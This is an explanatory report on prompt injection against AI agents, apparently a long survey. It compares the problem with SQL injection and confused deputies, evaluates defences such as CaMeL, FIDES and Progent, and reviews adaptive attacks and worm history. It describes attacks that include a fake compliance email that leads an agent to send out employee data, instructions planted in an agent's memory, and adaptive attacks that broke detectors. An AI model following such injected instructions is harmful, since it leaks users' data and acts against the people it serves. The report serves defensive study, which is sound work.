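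The scores have several limitations. The researchers put the passage in the slot for the user's message, and developers train models to answer users, so some of the failures without special measures are unsurprising. The scoring checks only whether the expected word appears in the reply, which *SecOPD* (2026) warns can overstate how often models follow injected instructions, because the word may appear inside a longer one or in a quotation from the injected text. The questions were also harmless trivia, such as the name for a group of crows, and a model that answers them might still refuse to leak a password. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the scores show the nature of the problem better than they show how often current models fail.

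In *ASIDE*, a follow-up experiment, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better label would solve the problem. They applied a fixed rotation to the numbers representing each token in the data, which gives every token a label that an attacker can't forge by typing. Across several small open models, this raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over ordinary markers, mostly with little loss of usefulness. In one model they examined closely, a simple classifier could distinguish instructions from data perfectly at the first stage of processing.

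Yet attacks still worked. On one set of indirect injections, the average success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent, but on another it fell only from 45 to 36 per cent. Evidently, a model can still follow an instruction labelled as data, even when every token is reliably labelled. A parameterised query identifies which part is a value and also prevents the database from running it. The method from Zverev and colleagues identifies which text is data and makes the model less likely to follow instructions in it, but cannot guarantee that it won't. Their method also requires someone to know beforehand which text is data, which is reasonable for an email program but not for a general assistant.

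### Rival comparisons

Williams-King and colleagues compare prompt injection to memory corruption. They argue that a defender can't win an arms race in which code and data have no clear boundary and the attacker can write inputs of any complexity, so they advise building a different environment. Pant and colleagues make the same comparison but put more weight on how buffer overflows were contained, which they say took roughly three decades of overlapping measures. Someone who accepts this precedent should expect many partial defences and then an expensive rebuild.

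Memory corruption is a better precedent than SQL injection for understanding why successive patches for prompt injection have failed. It is less helpful as a guide to redesigning systems, because Rust's designers could state exactly what a program must not do to memory, but nobody can yet say exactly how a document may and may not influence a model that has to read it.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, call prompt injection "the XSS [cross-site scripting] of the AI era". The comparison fits indirect injection well, because in both attacks someone leaves text on a web page and another person's software later processes it with that person's access. The precedent suggests that defending against prompt injection will take years of work, with different treatment for different kinds of content and a policy that limits what a loaded page can do.

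The main remedy doesn't work for prompt injection, though. Output encoding can make an angle bracket harmless, but no encoding can preserve the meaning of "send me the file" for a model while preventing the sentence from influencing the model's output, because the meaning itself causes the harm.

Older telephone networks sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices, and people who played the right tone could make free calls. Phone companies later moved the control signals to a separate channel. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, has compared language models to those networks, and Narisetty and colleagues quote his view that mixing data with commands "is at the root of many of our computer security vulnerabilities". They also mention the telephone case as an analogy, but make no claim about why the companies moved the signals.

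For an agent, the matching defence is to keep permissions out of the text, so that nothing in an email can authorise a payment. But while a telephone network could connect a call without understanding it, an agent has to read the email to decide what to do next, so the email's content will always have some control over what the agent does.

Norm Hardy described the confused deputy problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging information, and one user named the billing file. The compiler overwrote the records because it had permission to change that file, even though the user did not.

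A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges by someone who lacks them. Hardy's remedy was for the user to hand over permission for a file along with its name. A user without permission for the billing file would have had none to hand over, and the compiler would have had no reason to use its own permission.

David C prefers this comparison but calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler only used the wrong authority to carry out a request, whereas a model can also misidentify whose request it is carrying out. David C sees no cure for that and so advises limiting what the model can do. One rule, which David C takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no access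 to tools that a stranger shouldn't use.

The rule works even if nobody ever understands why models confuse instructions with data. But it makes assistants less useful, because an assistant that has just read a customer's complaint may need the company's order records to answer it.

**Social engineering** means tricking a person into giving away information or access, as in a phone scam. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a form of social engineering. In December 2025 the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

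OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a prompt injection attack that outside researchers found in 2025. An email posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It claimed that the reader's AI assistant was authorised to send an employee's name and address to a compliance system, which the attacker controlled. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about new employees. OpenAI argues that filters usually miss such messages because they would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

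OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some workers to believe them, so its payment system caps refunds even when the worker is fooled. OpenAI recommends working out what controls would apply to a human in the agent's position and building those. David C recommends something similar, although OpenAI's reasoning starts from gullible people and David C's from a confused program.

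The Decoder called OpenAI's earlier comparison with scams misleading, and there are good reasons to be wary of it. Few recruiters would approve a candidate because a hidden line in the CV told them to, so some of these failures don't resemble human gullibility. A con artist gets only a few chances with one employee, while an attacker can privately test thousands of wordings on a model and use the best one against every customer who has that model. OpenAI also sells agents, and the comparison with scams sets a lower standard for them than one with SQL injection would, because nobody expects a company to abolish scams. The case for refund caps still holds, since they help whatever the reason an agent goes wrong.

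### If someone cured prompt injection

Tallam (2026) argues in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that separating instructions from data would not leave only familiar security problems, as some people who accept the SQL comparison expect. In Tallam's example, no agent can be tricked by anything it reads. Two agents retrieve data from different sources, and a third combines the results to answer a user. The system still has to establish whether each agent was entitled to its data, and whether the third agent and the user were entitled to the combination.

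Suppose one source lists pay by grade and another lists the grade of everyone on a team. An employee may be allowed to see either one, but together they reveal what each colleague earns. Tallam also asks how much authority an agent should inherit when another agent passes it a task, and what to do with results already produced when someone loses access halfway through the job. Tallam argues that no single technique solves such problems the way parameterised queries solved SQL injection.

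Tallam's central point is sound and the history of SQL supports it, although Tallam works for a company that sells an AI platform to businesses. Parameterised queries don't control who can see what. In an online shop that never checks who placed an order, a correctly parameterised query will still fetch a stranger's order. Parts of the problem are older than AI, and database designers have worried for decades about harmless facts that become sensitive in combination. Agents make it larger in scale because they can combine sources and delegate tasks many times over without a person looking at any of the steps.

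### Where the comparison helps and where it misleads

The comparison with SQL injection is most useful to a developer who is about to connect a model to outside text. It draws attention to where that text enters and gives the developer good reason to distrust lists of forbidden phrases. David C notes that an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

The comparison with SQL injection makes prompt injection seem easier to fix than it is. A programmer can fix most of a website's SQL injection flaws by searching the code for queries built by pasting in user input and replacing each one. The same search in a product built on a language model would flag every place where the model reads outside content, which is often the product's whole purpose, and there is no equivalent replacement. A developer who expects a fix to arrive may also connect the dangerous tools now and plan to secure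 them later.

A bank that treats the hidden instruction as SQL injection might let its assistant make payments and rely on its supplier to keep instructions and data apart. A bank that treats the assistant as a confusable deputy would let it read transactions but not make payments, which customers would enter themselves on a separate screen. An attacker could still make the second bank's assistant give a wrong answer about this month's spending, but could not use it to move money.

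## Do the fixes from software security work for AI agents?

A bank that doesn't let its assistant make payments assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the assistant, and limits the damage they can do. Since 2025, researchers have tried to extend this approach to agents that need to send messages and move money, by checking the agents' actions from outside the model. These designs stop most attacks in tests, but they often make agents slower or less useful, and few people have tried as hard to break them as to break defences inside the model.

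### Three ideas from the 1970s

A reference monitor is a fixed mechanism that sits outside a program and checks every action the program attempts against a policy. J. P. Anderson described it in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. The program must not be able to bypass or alter the monitor, and the monitor must be small enough for people to verify. Phone operating systems work roughly this way when they refuse an app's request for another app's private files, whether or not the app is malicious.

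Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the access its task needs. An agent that summarises email needs to read messages but not send them.

K. J. Biba's 1977 integrity model deals with contamination. Narisetty and colleagues apply it to agents by forbidding a model that has read untrusted data from authorising a trusted action. An agent that had opened a stranger's email could no longer make a payment, even if the email was harmless. Like David C's rule about dropping a model's privileges, this rule works without anyone having to recognise an attack, but it blocks a lot of legitimate activity.

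*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that developers should treat the model as something that may misbehave, the way an operating system treats any program it runs. It analyses eleven real attacks on agents, and in all eleven the system failed to control where information went.

The paper also explains why ideas from software security fit agents badly. An app's developer knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent gets a new job with every request, and what the job involves may become clear only partway through. So a person or program has to write a new policy for each request.

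### Sending Bob a file

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to build such a boundary. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the budget to Bob, whose address is in the notes from their last meeting. Other people can edit those notes, and an attacker has added a false address for Bob.

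A language model first turns the request into a short program, something like this:

```
notes   = read_notes("last meeting")
address = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
budget  = get_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attach=budget)
```

This planning model receives only the user's request, not the notes, so nothing in the notes can add a step, such as forwarding the user's inbox.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and tags them with their source. To find the address, it calls a second language model that has no tools. This model reads the false line and may well return the attacker's address. But it can return only an address, and it can't act on any other instruction in the notes.

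The interpreter gives the address the same tag as the notes, because the address came from them. It also tags the budget with a list of the people who may read it. Before running the last line, it checks the policy, which allows email only to trusted recipients. The attacker's address came from notes that other people can edit and isn't among the user's contacts, so the interpreter prompts the user and sends the budget to the attacker only if the user approves.

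Writing the program before reading the notes resembles setting a query's structure before adding the values. This isn't enough to protect an agent, because a wrong value can do the damage without changing the structure. Willison proposed separating a planning model from a reading model in April 2023. The DeepMind researchers pointed out that such a system could still send the file to the false address, so they added the tags.

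The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and workplace-chat systems, with 629 attack cases. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system, and that no attack of the kinds CaMeL was meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as the undefended system.

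These figures don't include the work people have to do. Someone has to write and update the policies, and users have to respond to the interpreter's approval requests. Willison, who calls CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't just add more AI, worries that people who see too many of these requests will approve everything.

### Labels and permission lists

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels each piece of data by how far to trust it and by who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces, the result gets the stricter label. If Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. (This would not prevent the pay leak in Tallam's example, because that employee may read both sources.)

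Under such rules, a single untrusted email would lower the trust label of the whole conversation and stop the agent from doing much else. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text where the planning model can't see it. A second model, which has no tools, can answer narrow questions about the text in a fixed format such as yes or no.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Attacks got through without the policies, so hiding the text was not enough alone. With policies on, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both ran on o1, a stronger OpenAI model. Careful handling of untrusted text can therefore recover some of the usefulness lost to strict rules.

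A developer can insert Progent between an existing agent and its tools, so it is easier to adopt than CaMeL, which requires a rebuilt agent. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever Alice's to-do email says. At first, the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's workplace chat, so the agent needs permission to read messages and post. One of those messages contains an injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the agent would need permission for that too.

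A language model writes the list of permitted actions and proposes changes to it during the task. Since an attacker might fool this model as well, a separate program uses strict logic to compare the old and new lists. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but changes that add permissions need the user's approval. The user can approve the chat post and refuse the forwarding.

Progent cut the attack success rate (the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal) from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on another benchmark. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every added permission automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the permission lists instead, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of changes added permissions, so a careful user would have had few questions to answer.

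### What these designs leave open

A program can leak private information through its behavior, even if it never sends the information itself. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel. For example, if a program loads a picture from an outside website only when a private file mentions a merger, the site's owner can learn about the merger from whether the request arrives. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two side channels in CaMeL itself, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that tracking every way private data influences a program's behavior would make the monitor larger and harder to verify.

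The labels can also be wrong. Most designs trust whatever the user enters, which may include pasted text that a stranger wrote. In FIDES, data that someone forgets to label counts as trusted. A dishonest colleague's email may be labeled trusted because it comes from inside the company.

An agent's memory is a particular risk. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can store an attacker's rule and retrieve it in a later session as trusted guidance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an actual attack of a similar kind on ChatGPT's Mac app, in which an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker.

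None of these designs prevents harm done purely in text. If a poisoned report makes an agent tell its user that a failing supplier is sound, the user may sign the contract even though the agent has made no forbidden tool call. CaMeL excludes such attacks from its goals, and Progent leaves them to defences inside the model.

Permission lists work best when each tool does one thing, but many coding agents have a command line, which can do almost anything. In another case from the position paper, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it let one simple network command run freely, and that command was enough to leak secret keys. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose only tool was a command line, and attacks succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time on average across 19 models. A policy for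 such an agent has to judge the contents of each command, which is much harder than allowing or forbidding a tool by name.

The hardest cases are tasks in which untrusted text has to determine the action. Even an ordinary request like "Add any meeting requests in my email to my calendar" requires the agent to let strangers' messages influence the calendar. The usual answer is to ask the user to confirm, and Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field. A designer could let strangers propose meetings but not invite anyone else or attach files, which would limit the harm without the agent having to decide whether each request is genuine.

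### What happened to defences inside the model

The alternative is to make the model itself resist injections, or to have another model screen what it reads. Many such defences were reported to keep attackers' success rates close to zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that these rates were poor predictors of how well the defences would withstand a determined attacker.

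Most developers had tested their defences on a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they must beat. In one method, a program generated candidate injections, tried them on the defended system, kept those that came closest to working and used a language model to vary them. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 people.

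They broke all twelve defences they tried, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten were defences against prompt injection and two were against jailbreaks. The table shows results for eight of the ten.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text with special symbols so the model can tell what to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
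| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for tool calls that still occur | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. Many of the winning injections didn't look like attacks. One claimed that company policy required the agent to delete a tracking file whenever it rescheduled a meeting. A detector strict enough to catch that injection would also block many real office messages.

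In a subset of the tests, people working together succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and some of the automated attacks could see a detector's confidence score, which real attackers often can't. The results therefore show that attackers can break these defences, but they don't measure how often criminals do so. The researchers still recommend detectors as one layer of defence because detectors stop unsophisticated attacks.

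*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. The attacker tried to extract secrets from a model protected in nine different ways. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easiest to write when the defender knows exactly what must not get out, as with a password. It would be much harder to write one that blocks anything embarrassing to the company.

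### Have the outside defences faced the same test?

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent have had little testing against attacks designed specifically to beat them. Their main results come from AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks, the same kind of test that had made weaker defences look strong. Shi and colleagues, who developed Progent, also attacked it by trying to mislead the model that writes its permission lists, and succeeded between roughly 0.5 and 4.2 per cent of the time.

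In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated that experiment independently. They disguised the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, to get the list-writing model to permit it. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. This adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tried eight user tasks in each of three simulated workplaces. In one of the three, no attack succeeded even without a defence. The researchers used one handwritten disguise and suspect that its gentle wording made the agent less likely to obey, so a better attack might have succeeded more often. They also work for a company building security tools of this kind. In this test, Progent cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2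 to 27.1 per cent and made the system call a language model about 15 times as often.

By November 2026, AgentDojo's original attacks had become too weak to distinguish one defence from another. Chang and colleagues ran 40 of them on GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, and none succeeded, even without a defence. They then used another model to write a harder variant of each. The new attacks stayed close to the user's topic, applied only under a stated condition, and were designed to change the content of the agent's actions rather than its choice of tools.

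Seven of the 40 new attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and one succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 11 of the 40 user tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections, let three attacks through and completed 36 tasks. Chance could easily explain the difference in successful attacks between the two defences, but not the difference in completed tasks. On these figures, many companies would choose PromptArmor. But nobody had optimised the attacks against PromptArmor, and Nasr and colleagues broke several defences that also rely on a model to spot injections.

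### How much can an attacker gain by trying again?

Every model in one large public contest was vulnerable, though most attacks failed. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

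Contestants could see the conversation before their injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. But they also had to hide the attack, which made it harder, since a thief who needs only one transfer may not care whether the victim notices afterwards. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so the contestants were not running out of ideas.

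A success rate per attempt is hard to interpret without knowing what happens when the attacker tries again. The security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with stronger attacks, which succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time at one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63.0 per cent within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance, the figures would be:

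```
within 10 attempts:   1 − 0.953^10   ≈ 38%
within 100 attempts:  1 − 0.953^100  ≈ 99%
```

The estimate is close to the measured figure for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred. If attempts were independent, fewer than 1 per cent of cases would survive a hundred of them, but 37 per cent did in the test.

The most likely explanation is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If an attack had a 7.5 per cent chance per attempt in 63 per cent of cases and no chance in the rest, it would succeed in 4.7 per cent of cases at one attempt, 34 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within a hundred. These rates almost match the measurements. Other patterns would fit too, and attacks might succeed in the resistant cases after a thousand attempts. But the figures don't show that repeated attempts always succeed eventually, although Narisetty and colleagues suggest this when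 they describe the failure rate as climbing "toward certainty".

The fact that some cases resist attack only partly helps someone running an agent, because they usually can't tell whether their own use is one of those cases. An attacker can also try many targets and concentrate on the ones where attacks succeed.

### Training against an automated attacker

Models have improved a great deal since Opus 4.5, partly because developers changed how they train them. Nasr and colleagues had noted that training on a fixed set of attacks fails, and that in earlier work on image recognition, adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when the attacker kept searching for new attacks as the model learned.

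OpenAI now does something similar. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. GPT-Red was rewarded for causing genuine failures, such as successful injections. The defending models were rewarded for resisting attacks and for finishing their original tasks, so they gained little by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and keeps GPT-Red private.

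OpenAI recreated the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues to test GPT-Red. GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, while people found one in 13 per cent. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

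GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models trained this way, fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary ability. The test used new scenarios, but the model had already learned to resist GPT-Red's methods, so the result may not hold for other attackers. In a Gray Swan test of indirect injections, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

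The table lists results for several models, mostly from the safety reports (system cards) that Anthropic publishes with its models. The February figures come from VentureBeat. The tests differ, so only the two July rows are directly comparable.

| Model and date of figures | Setting | Success at one attempt | Success after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | Coding | 4.7% | 63.0% within 100 |
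| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Coding, tools and graphical interfaces | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Coding, tools and graphical interfaces | – | 20.0% within 15 |

The two rows for Opus 4.6 show how much the setting matters. A company that read only the coding result might underestimate the risk of giving the same model control of a desktop. Extra safeguards reduced the graphical-interface figure only to 57.1 per cent. Coding results have since remained low. According to Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks in June 2026 succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time against Anthropic's next generation of models, compared with 2.09 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

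Opus 5's 2.0 per cent figure comes from a fixed set of 1,130 attacks, and such sets have made defences look stronger than they were before. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time in a separate browser test, and that none succeeded in 129 scenarios once Anthropic switched on two further safeguards. One scans incoming text for injections, and the other reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real use, no failures in 129 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent.

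A classifier that reviews an agent's risky actions serves as a reference monitor, but it can make mistakes that a fixed rule would not. However, a fixed rule can't judge whether an unusual request is legitimate. An email agent could use both, with a rule that private files go only to known contacts and a classifier that reviews everything the rule allows.

Even a very low failure rate matters when millions of people use similar agents. If an attacker sent one injection to each of a million agents and 0.2 per cent followed it, 2,000 people would be affected. The rule about known contacts would prevent any of those agents from emailing a private file to the attacker's unfamiliar address.

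## What did past computer worms do, and how did institutions respond?

The attacker in that example has to send an injection to every agent, but someone who releases a worm has to reach only one machine, because each infected machine attacks others. Worms caused some of the internet's worst emergencies, and the first big one led directly to the first emergency response team.

### The Morris worm

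In November 1988 the internet linked about 60,000 computers, mostly for research. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on it at about 5 p.m. on November 2. By the next morning the worm had overloaded machines at universities, NASA and national laboratories across the United States.

Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* describes how the 1988 Morris worm got into computers. The worm exploited a buffer overflow in a program that provided information about a computer's users. It also used an injection attack on the main mail program, whose debugging option let a sender supply commands in place of a recipient's address. Many vendors and administrators had left that option switched on.

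The worm also guessed passwords, trying users' own names, then a list of 432 words, then the machine's dictionary. Some sites reported that it quickly guessed more than half of their passwords. Finally, many machines accepted one another's users without a password, so an infected machine could often log in to others. These methods were already familiar. Experienced programmers knew that some standard C routines allowed buffer overflows, and intruders had abused the trust between machines before.

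The worm did most of its harm by infecting the same machines repeatedly. When two copies met on one machine, one of them was supposed to quit, but it spent some time guessing passwords first. One copy in seven skipped the check and never quit. Spafford suggests that Morris may have added this rule so that nobody could stop the worm by running a fake copy, but the copies that piled up also made the worm easy to notice. At the University of Utah, the average number of programs competing for one machine's processor climbed to 100, from a normal level below 10. Princeton's main computer crashed.

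Nobody has established what the worm was for. It contained no code to damage files or to stop it from spreading. Spafford points out that Morris has never publicly explained the worm, which people often describe as an experiment that went wrong. Morris also declined to speak to a Cornell commission, which called the release "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences", according to Tech Insider's *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*. The commission considered the release neither the work of a genius nor the act of a criminal, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*, but a jury later convicted Morris.

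The usual figure of 6,000 machines infected by the Morris worm is little better than a guess. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, traces it to an estimate that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the machines at MIT. Someone then applied that percentage to the whole internet. This was unreliable because the worm ran on only two makes of computer, and the proportion of those computers varied between sites. A Harvard researcher surveyed users over the internet and estimated the total at between 1,000 and 3,000.

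Estimates of the cost varied even more. Virus Bulletin's *Morris Sentenced* reports that an anti-virus trade association claimed $96 million, which the Cornell commission dismissed as self-serving, and that most informed observers preferred Spafford's figure of $200,000. Spafford's figure looks too low, because GAO reports that two government laboratories alone put their losses at $172,500, which would leave $27,500 for everyone else.

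### How administrators stopped it

The people who stopped the worm were mostly university programmers who already knew one another. Berkeley sent out a first patch before 6 a.m. on Thursday, and by Friday evening most sites were clean.

People fighting the Morris worm had to coordinate over the network it was clogging, and many sites had disconnected. At 3.34 a.m. on Thursday, a Harvard programmer whom Morris had telephoned posted an anonymous warning with three steps for stopping the worm, but the message took more than a day to get through. On Thursday afternoon, people at Purdue University found that the mail patch alone didn't prevent reinfection. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT had known this for over 12 hours but hadn't publicised it.

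Outsiders had a harder time. Los Alamos National Laboratory had no expert on the affected operating system and received conflicting fixes, according to the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988). Its staff couldn't tell which fixes would work or who had written them. Slayton and Clarke (2020) recount in *Trusting Infrastructure* that even insiders sometimes wondered whether a patch was a virus, or whether the person on the phone was really from MIT.

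### Four part-time staff

On 8 November, more than 75 researchers and officials met to review the attack. They credited the "old boy network" of computer scientists and gave the government very little credit. Their recommendations included a national coordination centre, a team of specialists on call, and a bank of telephone lines for distributing patches if the network failed.

DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had sponsored the early internet, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. Accounts of its founding differ. Communications of the ACM dates it to 14 November. Spafford writes that the meeting produced no centre, and that an unrelated break-in on 29 November prompted DARPA to act. But the Pentagon's file includes a memorandum that officials approved by telephone on 18 November, and it already mentions a prototype centre at Carnegie Mellon.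 So the break-in can't have been the original cause, though it may have sped up the public announcement on 6 December.

CERT received its first call that night. According to Slayton and Clarke, DARPA and the university had only a handshake agreement, and by the end of the first week the director, Richard Pethia, had found four people to work part-time. Some had no experience in computer security. One of them, Mark Zajicek, took down callers' details and passed them to experts. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, decided she could do that too, and later became a leader in helping other teams start.

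The team covered only two networks, and it couldn't make anyone write or install a patch. More than a month after the worm, several vendors reportedly still hadn't supplied patches for the two software flaws. One vendor told GAO that it had to prepare about 12 patches for each fix because it sold several kinds of computer with several versions of the operating system. GAO concluded that nobody was in charge of security for the internet as a whole.

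### Why trust took more than a decade

Response teams handle information that could help an attacker, such as details of unpatched flaws. In 1988, the people sharing this information could rely on friendship. Slayton and Clarke, who interviewed early responders in the United States, Europe and Asia, show how hard it was to replace friendship with a basis for trust that worked among larger groups.

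A worm called WANK, which spread on a different network in 1989, was an early reminder that response teams needed to share information. Analysts at separate sites made small errors that kept them from realizing they were all studying the same program. The next year, 11 teams, nine of them from the US government, formed an association later called FIRST. A new team could join if a member nominated it and two-thirds of the steering committee approved. By September 1996 FIRST had 59 members. Companies had become the largest group, and members worried that competing firms with confidential clients wouldn't share what they knew.

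In 1998, leading responders published standards for how a team should describe its work and communicate securely, but teams still had to judge whether others would follow them. When the Melissa virus spread in March 1999, FIRST needed almost four days to collect reports from its members and summarise what was happening. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, a German responder, recalled that "most of the global map was blank".

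European teams had already tried a joint centre, which closed in 1999 after some of them began to see it as a competitor. They replaced it with a more modest service that checked, for a fee, whether a team followed good practice. It had accredited eight teams by the end of 2001 and 48 by 2006. Asian teams founded their own association in 2003, partly because they needed help translating during incidents. Chinese, Japanese and Korean teams began joint exercises the following year, at a time when nationalist hackers in China and Korea often attacked Japanese sites.

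Technology didn't remove the need for personal contact among incident responders. European teams helped design a standard format for exchanging data about incidents, but it had so many options that teams first had to agree privately on how to use it. A European training course added a social evening because participants wanted time to get to know one another. A similar network for AI incidents could copy the standards and membership rules almost at once, but trust between its members would probably take years to build.

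It is also hard to show how much the teams achieved. Spafford complained in 2003 that CERT published warnings weeks or months after mailing lists had, if at all, and had apparently done little about several recent outbreaks. He thought the lesson of 1988 was that many people working together respond better than a single centre. The system has improved in that respect. AUSCERT's *Computer Emergency Response Teams in 2026* (2026) counts more than 800 teams affiliated with FIRST, although their funding and authority vary widely.

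### From email to Slammer

Melissa arrived as a Word document. When someone opened it, code inside emailed it to the first 50 entries in that person's address book. ILOVEYOU, in May 2000, was disguised as a love letter and emailed itself to everyone in the address book. Neither was strictly a worm, because a person had to open the file. But the emails came from someone the recipient knew, so the usual advice to distrust strangers didn't help. Spafford blames the design of Windows, which let code in a document use the address book and the mail program.

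In July 2001, the Code Red worm spread without any action by users. It tried internet addresses at random and infected more than 359,000 machines in a day. Slammer, which appeared in January 2003, exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's database software and spread far faster than Code Red. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports about 75,000 infected machines. Slammer contained no destructive code, but its traffic caused flight cancellations and put cash machines out of action.

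A simple model from the study of epidemics describes how such worms grow:

```
dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)
```

I is the number of infected machines, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and dI/dt is the rate of new infections. β is the number of machines that each infected machine infects per second when almost every vulnerable machine is still clean. The term in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines that are still clean. As this share shrinks, a larger proportion of infection attempts hit machines that already have the worm, and growth slows.

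While I is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ β. Moore and colleagues found that Slammer doubled about every 8.5 seconds in its first minute:

```
β = ln 2 / 8.5 ≈ 0.082 per second
```

Each infected machine infected another about every 12 seconds. The number of infected machines doubled in less time than that because newly infected machines started attacking at once.

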